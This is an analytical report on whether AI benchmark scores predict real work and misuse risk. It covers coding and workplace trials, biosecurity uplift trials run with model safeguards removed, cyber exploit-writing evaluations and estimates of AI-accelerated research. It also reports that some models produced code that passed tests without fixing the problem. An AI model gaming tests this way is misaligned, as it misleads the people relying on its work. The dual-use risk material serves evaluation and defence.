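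People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a newer model can make people more productive than its recent predecessor did, but it comes from one task with an easily measured outcome. The speed-up also doesn't measure how much better the final scripts were. Optimisation usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so an 80% gain in speed could mean a much smaller gain in the end result.

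A trial of two nearly equal models would have to be far larger than one comparing Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which were released months apart. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in speed if working times vary between people by a factor of about two, roughly the spread METR found when it timed people on its own tasks.

| True difference in speed | People needed per group |
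|---|---|
| 1.8 times | about 22 |
| 10% | about 850 |
| 5% | about 3,200 |

These numbers would be smaller if each person used both models on different tasks, because differences between people would no longer affect the comparison. But few organisations would pay for a trial big enough to detect a 5% difference, and the models would probably be out of date before it finished. Most evidence about closely matched models therefore has to come from graded work.

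### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark's ranking can differ from a ranking by quality. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models for three projects and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

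On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any code that failed the tests. A small check found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on one of 27 issues, although with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. Such tests can be too strict because programmers write them to check one particular solution, as OpenAI explained in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

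For small differences, the reviews of individual models are more informative than the average. All five attempted the same 95 issues.

| Model | Issues passed | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Fewest passes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes, but also more that passed without fixing the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few more acceptable changes, but more that fell short only on quality |
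| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality over Opus 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 21 more issues than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a large gain in acceptable work. Smaller differences predicted code quality poorly. Opus 4 passed nine more issues than 3.7 Sonnet with little gain in acceptable changes, while Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4 but wrote noticeably better code. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were one issue apart, but a team that had to maintain the code would have had good reason to prefer Opus 4.

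This evidence comes from one benchmark, four reviewers and about 60 passing changes for each of the top models. METR also expects better instructions would remove many of the faults.

The study's evidence is less clear on whether the gap between benchmark scores and useful work is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

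### Work that a client would pay for

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, extended this kind of grading to other professions. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and include preparing legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons.

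The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month later, produced a very different result. It contains 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at the launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

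Those scores are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models. The comparison is still useful because, in the same autumn, the leading models came close to human professionals on one measure and almost always failed on the other. GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with the necessary materials, while a freelance project can fail because of one corrupt file or missing part. A percentage of "real work" means little unless readers know how long the jobs were and what standard the work had to meet.

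The Remote Labor Index also had the reverse of a saturated benchmark's problem, because models failed almost every project. A score of 2.5% means six successful projects, and one more success adds 0.4 points. A task that models fail 97.5% of the time gives as little information about their ability as one they pass 97.5% of the time.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say in *GDPx* that developers still report GDPval more often than any other general-purpose benchmark when they release a model. They consider it badly outdated because OpenAI designed its tasks before models could work as agents. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. Specialist companies helped write its 206 tasks. The best model scored 12% in early November 2026, and almost every model scored zero in finance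 and law.

If each GDPx task counts as either solved or unsolved, 12% is about 25 tasks, and two models could differ by up to six points by chance. Safety filters also lowered some scores by stopping Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from completing certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Kan and colleagues were pleased that the ranking matched their own impression of the models. Their impression is weak support for the ranking, because METR's developers had badly misjudged their own speed and the reviewers had presumably seen the public leaderboards.

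By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Epoch AI had found similar unevenness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra using ordinary benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index (166 to 164) but trailed it on the index's programming benchmarks (164 to 167). A software company choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on programming.

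### Real tasks and simulated workdays

Epoch AI has also tested the models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, which most benchmarks don't require. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

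Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. A model can earn 65% of the marks without finishing 65% of the jobs, because a report that is two-thirds right may still need a person to redo it. Hong later tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored close to perfect on other tests, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. The work at Epoch AI evidently requires something that those tests measure only partly or not at all.

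The tie at 65% could mean that the two-point gap on Epoch AI's index made no difference to this work, but it could equally be due to chance, with so few tasks. If the difference between two models' marks varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a real five-point advantage could easily go undetected. The gap on the index was also uncertain. Fable 5.1 was listed at 164 in Lee's comparison and at 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter, a difference as large as the gap.

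Scores differ much more on ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* reports results for 18 models in December 2026. Of the 56 simulated workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%. The 14-point gap between the top two is only about 1.6 standard errors if the models' failures are unrelated, so it could be due to chance, but chance can't explain how far both are ahead of those 13 models.

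Part of this spread may come from compounding errors, because small differences in reliability have a larger effect when many things must go right in one day. An employer who wants an agent to work unsupervised would care about the result either way. However, the test used simulated colleagues and rules, not real ones.

### Work that depends on judgment

All of these tests need a way to recognise good work, and the models do best where a program can recognise it. In the tests METR published in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that leading models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation. The tests also included tasks in which success depends on judgment.

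In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR took the arguments from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) had also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

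METR rated Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models had been clearly below it. But METR used none of the designs, so the bar must be lower than its standard for using one. A model could therefore improve a great deal on this task before it saved anyone any work.

Earlier tests of single models showed a similar split. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

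METR has only a few judgment tasks, and people have to score them, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving on them. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. The results do show that a lead on checkable work doesn't imply an equal lead on work like choosing a research direction, and that employers of researchers should test the two separately. They don't show that models can't develop good judgment.

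### Tasks that AI companies give their own models

AI developers can grade models on work that their staff assign, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such measurements inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. That 54-point difference between kinds of work is far larger than the usual gap between the top models on any one test. A manager might therefore gain more from choosing the right tasks for a model than from switching to its closest competitor.

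OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The length predicted from benchmark scores was 33 times the actual length inside OpenAI and 41 times the actual length inside Google.

These ratios depend on converting benchmark scores to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then converting the index to METR's time horizons. They are also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have completed, for example because it lacked a password or the request was unclear. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 94% of 15-minute tasks when all of them are possible. If 15% of real assignments are impossible, its success rate falls to 68% on one-hour assignments and about 80% on 15-minute ones.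 The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time therefore drops from an hour to about 15 minutes, although the model is no less able. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers, and even a fourfold correction would leave a ratio of about eight for OpenAI.

A constant exaggeration would not change the ranking of models. Naam argues, however, that the exaggeration is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's models complete in practice rose more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If so, a doubling on the chart would mean less than a doubling in practice, so the benchmark gap between an old model and a new one would overstate the practical gain.

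### Testing whether the rankings agree

Correlating benchmark scores with a separate measure of work across many models would show directly how well the rankings agree. METR's study of maintainers had five models and Epoch AI's study had six. With six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so both studies could have established only a very close relationship.

Adding weaker models would make a correlation easier to find but less useful to the buyer. In ORGWorld's results, most benchmarks would probably place the top two models above most of the bottom 13. That could produce a high correlation without showing which of the top two was better. Among the leaders alone, the narrower range of scores shrinks the correlation. If it falls to 0.20, a study would need about 190 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and there are far fewer leading models than that.

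Researchers can work around this by adding tasks instead of models. If two models each do 1,000 varied tasks, graders who don't know which model did the work can compare them precisely. Repeating this for several closely matched pairs would show how often the model with the higher benchmark score also did the better work. The tasks would have to come from many workplaces, since 1,000 tasks from one company would mostly show which model suited that company.

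### Overstated levels and understated gaps

Benchmarks may overstate how useful models are because they leave out context, quality and review, and the evidence for this is good. Maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, Epoch AI's staff found gaps in the work of models with near-perfect scores elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and to base their difficulty on what earlier AI could do.

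Saturated benchmarks may instead understate progress, because the remaining gains appear only on harder work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, but its test score barely reflected the improvement, and models differed widely in ORGWorld on work that lasts a whole day. The pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which were released four months apart, found a large difference in how productive people were with each model. However, neither model was near the ceiling of every benchmark, so the pilot is weaker evidence about saturation.

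Both readings can be true of the same benchmark, because one is about how high the scores are and the other is about the gap between them. Suppose A and B score 97% and 98% on a test of short tasks, but clients accept 30% of A's finished projects and 45% of B's. The test scores greatly overstate how much work either model can do alone, and they make a large difference between the models look trivial. On other projects, B might have no advantage or A might do better, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4 suggests. A one-point lead near the ceiling is therefore a reason to test both models on the work itself before paying more for one of them.

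The buyer at the insurance company can do this more easily than most researchers. She can't rely on GDPx, which deliberately excludes insurance, but her company has plenty of claims to test the models on. If A's true error rate is 3% and B's is 2%, testing both on the same 3,800 claims would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided their errors are unrelated or tend to fall on the same claims. Using old claims whose correct outcome the company already knows would spare her staff most of the checking.

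## Misuse trials: do higher-scoring models make dangerous tasks easier?

Researchers can't ask people to attempt something dangerous and count how many succeed, so they use safer tasks that need some of the same knowledge or skill. In an uplift trial, some participants use AI models while others have only the internet. The tasks range from written questions to weeks of laboratory work. The most realistic trials are slow and expensive, so they cover few models.

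### From a test score to harm

To cause harm with biology, a person needs intent, relevant knowledge, a workable plan, the hands-on skill to carry it out, and materials. Lacking any one of these is enough to stop the attempt. A question-and-answer benchmark measures only the knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, has 279 questions about solving practical problems in virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

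Models can therefore score near the maximum on a knowledge test while a later step still limits what people can do. Suppose that 90% of people who intend harm can find the facts they need, 20% of those can make a workable plan, 5% of those can do the laboratory work, and 20% of those can get the materials. About 18 in 10,000 then succeed. Raising the first figure from 90% to 99% adds about two more per 10,000, while raising the laboratory figure from 5% to 10% adds 18.

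A better model may also strengthen several links at once, since it can draft a plan and suggest what to do when an experiment fails. If planning, skill and access to materials each become 20% more likely, the probability of having all three rises by 73%. The effect of a small gain in ability depends on which links it strengthens.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. This estimate is only a judgment, but it implies that they expected other barriers to prevent much of the effect.

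### Written tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. In most biology tests of this kind, test-takers must mark every correct statement in a list of four to ten, so one mistake loses the whole question. Experts averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. The study compared models with experts and had no group of novices, so it couldn't measure uplift.

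More recent models score more than twice the expert average, and their scores differ little. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for three models on an updated version of the VCT and two results from the earlier version.

| Model | Updated version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 59% |

Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by four points on one version of the benchmark and trails it by three on the other. If the test uses all 279 questions and the models' failures are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so neither gap means much. Anthropic drew the same conclusion. The benchmark has stagnated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms. It stopped being reassuring to the safety official earlier, when models passed the experts.

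Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge, so a quiz on it would not have revealed this weakness.

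### Help with planning

Planning trials resemble misuse more closely. In one, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. The control group had basic internet access, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

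Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made plans with substantially fewer critical failures. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Better models are a likely reason for the change, although the two experiments also had different participants.

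With only nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in average scores extends about one standard deviation (the typical spread between participants) in each direction. The trial could therefore detect a large benefit from Opus 4, but it couldn't have distinguished Opus 4 from a slightly better model. As Anthropic acknowledges, a good written plan can also fail if the person lacks materials, persistence or practical skill.

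### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer task under one of the two conditions. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3 and Claude Opus 4.

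Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On two of the three tests below, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
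| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the score of novices who had access to it. Users may therefore not get the full benefit of a better model. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found that exam's questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

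AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most. Model refusals and a missing section of the instructions also affected the result, so it is weak evidence for any explanation.

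Hardly anyone reported trouble with the models' safeguards. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting around them.

### Novices in the laboratory

The most realistic evidence comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants spent up to eight weeks on five practical tasks that represent steps in making a virus. They worked alone, and staff taught them only safety and the general use of AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

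The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells in culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though some secondary results favoured AI. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because the same people appear at every step and have to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. Still, a modest benefit is more likely than none. The researchers' combined model, which they chose after the main analysis, gives an 85.5%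 probability that AI helps on a typical task.

The advantage on computer-based tasks didn't carry over in full, even though both studies used models of the same generation. If it had, AI would have multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, raising success from 6.6% to about 23%. That is a ratio of 3.4, above the trial's interval, which ends at 2.62. For cell culture, the task on which AI seemed to help most, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with AI. Models that beat most virologists on a written test therefore didn't give novices a matching advantage in the laboratory.

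One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Similarly, when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their work. In the laboratory trial, the participants who used AI most were no more successful at cell culture than the others, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

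The pattern extends beyond novices. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Two readings of the laboratory result

Taken at face value, the trial suggests that models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with difficult practical work. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect, predicting that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the control group. The work was easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. Someone without that support would face more obstacles, and AI might not remove them.

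The alternative reading is that the trial was too small to detect a useful effect and tested models that were soon out of date. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than planned. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a twofold effect, but fairly good evidence against a fivefold one.

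Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because their orders included the right items. But they found that only 29 had used a correct combination and method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

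Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made several of these mistakes, and they handled poorly written questions better. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so a lack of practical skill was probably also a barrier. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate overstates how well the others would have done with better advice.

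Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard because some misuse may need only basic skills. The control group's results give this some support. More than half of the group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 pilot trial also performed surprisingly well with and without AI, but there were only eight of them and the procedures were basic. If novices can already do some of the work unaided, a trial may find little uplift even though the skill barrier is low.

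Models from mid-2025 probably gave these novices a modest benefit, and probably not a very large one. The trial can't show what the same people would achieve with models from late 2026, or what experts would achieve with either generation of models.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that developers released four leading models while the trial was running. A team of four had spent more than a year setting it up, but a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

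The author proposes running such trials about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean. Testers would still run the benchmarks on every model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT, but money is a smaller obstacle than the need for experienced staff. Adding another model costs relatively little once the participants are in place.

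The plan depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards if it runs on the company's own computers, but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Models A and B would be hard to compare even if researchers ran trials more often. Suppose 10% of novices complete a workflow with A and 15% with B, which would be a large difference in uplift. A trial would need about 680 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Partial progress would be easier to measure, but researchers would have to show that it leads to more completed workflows.

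### Trials with two strong models

Anthropic has compared strong models in trials of written work. In one, reported in April 2026, biologists with PhDs or similar training spent up to 16 hours writing a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made it fail.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
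|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Days in which to use the 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average critical failures | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| VCT score | – | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Scores on two long virology tasks | – | 79%, 91% | 81%, 94% |

People using Mythos Preview had about a third fewer critical failures than people using Opus 4.6, yet the two models were only two or three points apart on the long virology tasks. A small difference between high scores can accompany a much larger difference in the work people produce. The gap between the models was wider on the VCT, where both scored far below 100%.

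The evidence is thin, however. If the standard deviation in failures between people is three, the two groups differ by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance. People using the older Opus 4.5 also averaged one fewer failure than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had an extra day, so trial conditions or chance can move the averages by that much. A group with only the internet averaged 11.6 failures, so having any of these models mattered much more than which one people had.

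Nobody in the trial wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempts with Opus 4.6 and with Mythos Preview both contained two critical failures. If failures were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, the averages would imply a flawless procedure about 0.03% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 0.7% with Mythos Preview. Real failures aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how a flawless procedure can be many times as likely with one model as with another, even though attempts with either almost always fail.

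In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those from earlier models. The improvement in the first trial was on a known procedure, where knowing the literature helps a great deal. Inventing a workable plan also requires judging which ideas are feasible, and Anthropic's experts repeatedly found the model weak at this.

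The later models show the same contrast. In Anthropic's September tests, biologists who had tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equally or less helpful, which fits the models' nearly equal VCT scores. Separately, five small teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell teams with specialists from teams of general microbiologists, so the model seemed to make up for much of the generalists' missing knowledge. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much it helped.

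Graders thought that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take nearly twice as long to reproduce as work done with Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that no team's work, with any model so far, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The models improved much more at saving expert time than at producing a plan that would succeed.

None of these exercises tested two strong models with novices in a laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

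### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack also takes several steps. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and usually get through several more defences. Since almost all of this happens on computers, testers can let a model attempt the whole attack on copies of real software or simulated networks. Most of the evidence therefore shows what models can do alone, not how much they help people.

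The older tests are short exercises in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened program and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic used from Cybench, a popular set. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of that model's system card, reports that the model saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. It could also find previously unknown flaws in real software and write working exploits for them, with little human guidance.

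Harder tests still show differences between the leading models. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic rated it much better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* compares the later Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | About as good |
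| Writing exploits, two-hour limit | Close |
| Writing exploits, six-hour limit | Behind |
| Exploiting the flaws it finds | Far fewer successes |
| Attacks with several stages | Disappointing |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally good at finding flaws. The difference appeared when they had more time or had to complete more stages, as we would expect if small differences in reliability compounded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse, so the apparent size of the gap depends on the test.

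Success in a simulation also doesn't guarantee success against a real organisation. Simulated networks are usually smaller than real ones and contain deliberate flaws. Most have no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond.

### Why small gains may matter more in software

A small gain in ability may matter more for finding software flaws than for laboratory work, because each attempt takes little effort and a single success can be enough. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of finding a serious flaw on each attempt and another has a 0.2% chance. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the first has a 63% chance of finding at least one and the second has an 86% chance. With the same chances per attempt, a novice who had time for only five attempts in a laboratory would have a 0.5% chance of success with the first model and a 1% chance with the second.

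A computer can also check a suspected software flaw within seconds, while a biology experiment may take days to fail, often without showing why. Once a model has written a working exploit, people can use it against every system that runs the same software, whereas each new laboratory experiment takes time, materials and skill.

Small differences between models can also matter because of what defenders have already fixed. If a company has used model A to find and repair flaws in its software, the remaining flaws are mostly ones that A misses. Model B may score only slightly higher on a benchmark but still find some of them. An attacker who gets B before the company does would then have an advantage that the average scores don't show. If the company gets B first, it can repair those flaws before an attacker uses B to find them.

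These are reasons to expect small gains to matter, but the tests don't measure how many more attacks would succeed after a one-point gain. The comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 shows that finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. An attacker who must remain unnoticed also gets far fewer attempts than someone searching for flaws in a copy of the software.

How long the leaders' advantage lasts also matters, because people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, attackers will be able to use models with today's leading cyber abilities, free of a developer's restrictions, by the middle of 2027. When only B can carry out some attack, the safety official has a limited time to get software repaired before an open-weight model can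 do the same.

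## Observation of models in use, and of the risk judgments made about them

In a trial, researchers choose the task and decide who gets which model. They control neither when they observe people using models for ordinary work, but the work and its consequences are real. AI companies are a good place to look first, because their staff have the newest models and a model that speeds up AI research helps build the next one.

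### AI research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

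The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The scores alone don't determine how large each step on the scale is, so they can't determine how fast the models are improving.

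Models that Anthropic had not released made a difference to the result. From public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

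METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If that share applies to the rise from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more of them. AI was not yet making major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

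This is the best evidence so far that better models have a large effect on real work, but METR used benchmarks to measure what that work produced. METR showed that AI helps Anthropic make models that score higher, and said the link between higher scores and broader ability is uncertain.

Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

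In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, a much larger effect than METR measured. Kwa, who works at METR, has described how bottlenecks could produce such a difference, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding fills half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times as fast, a project still takes 54% as long as before, so the researcher finishes projects only 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. A huge gain on one part of a job can therefore be compatible with a modest gain on the whole. The choice of half is arbitrary, so 1.85 is close to METR's estimate only by coincidence.

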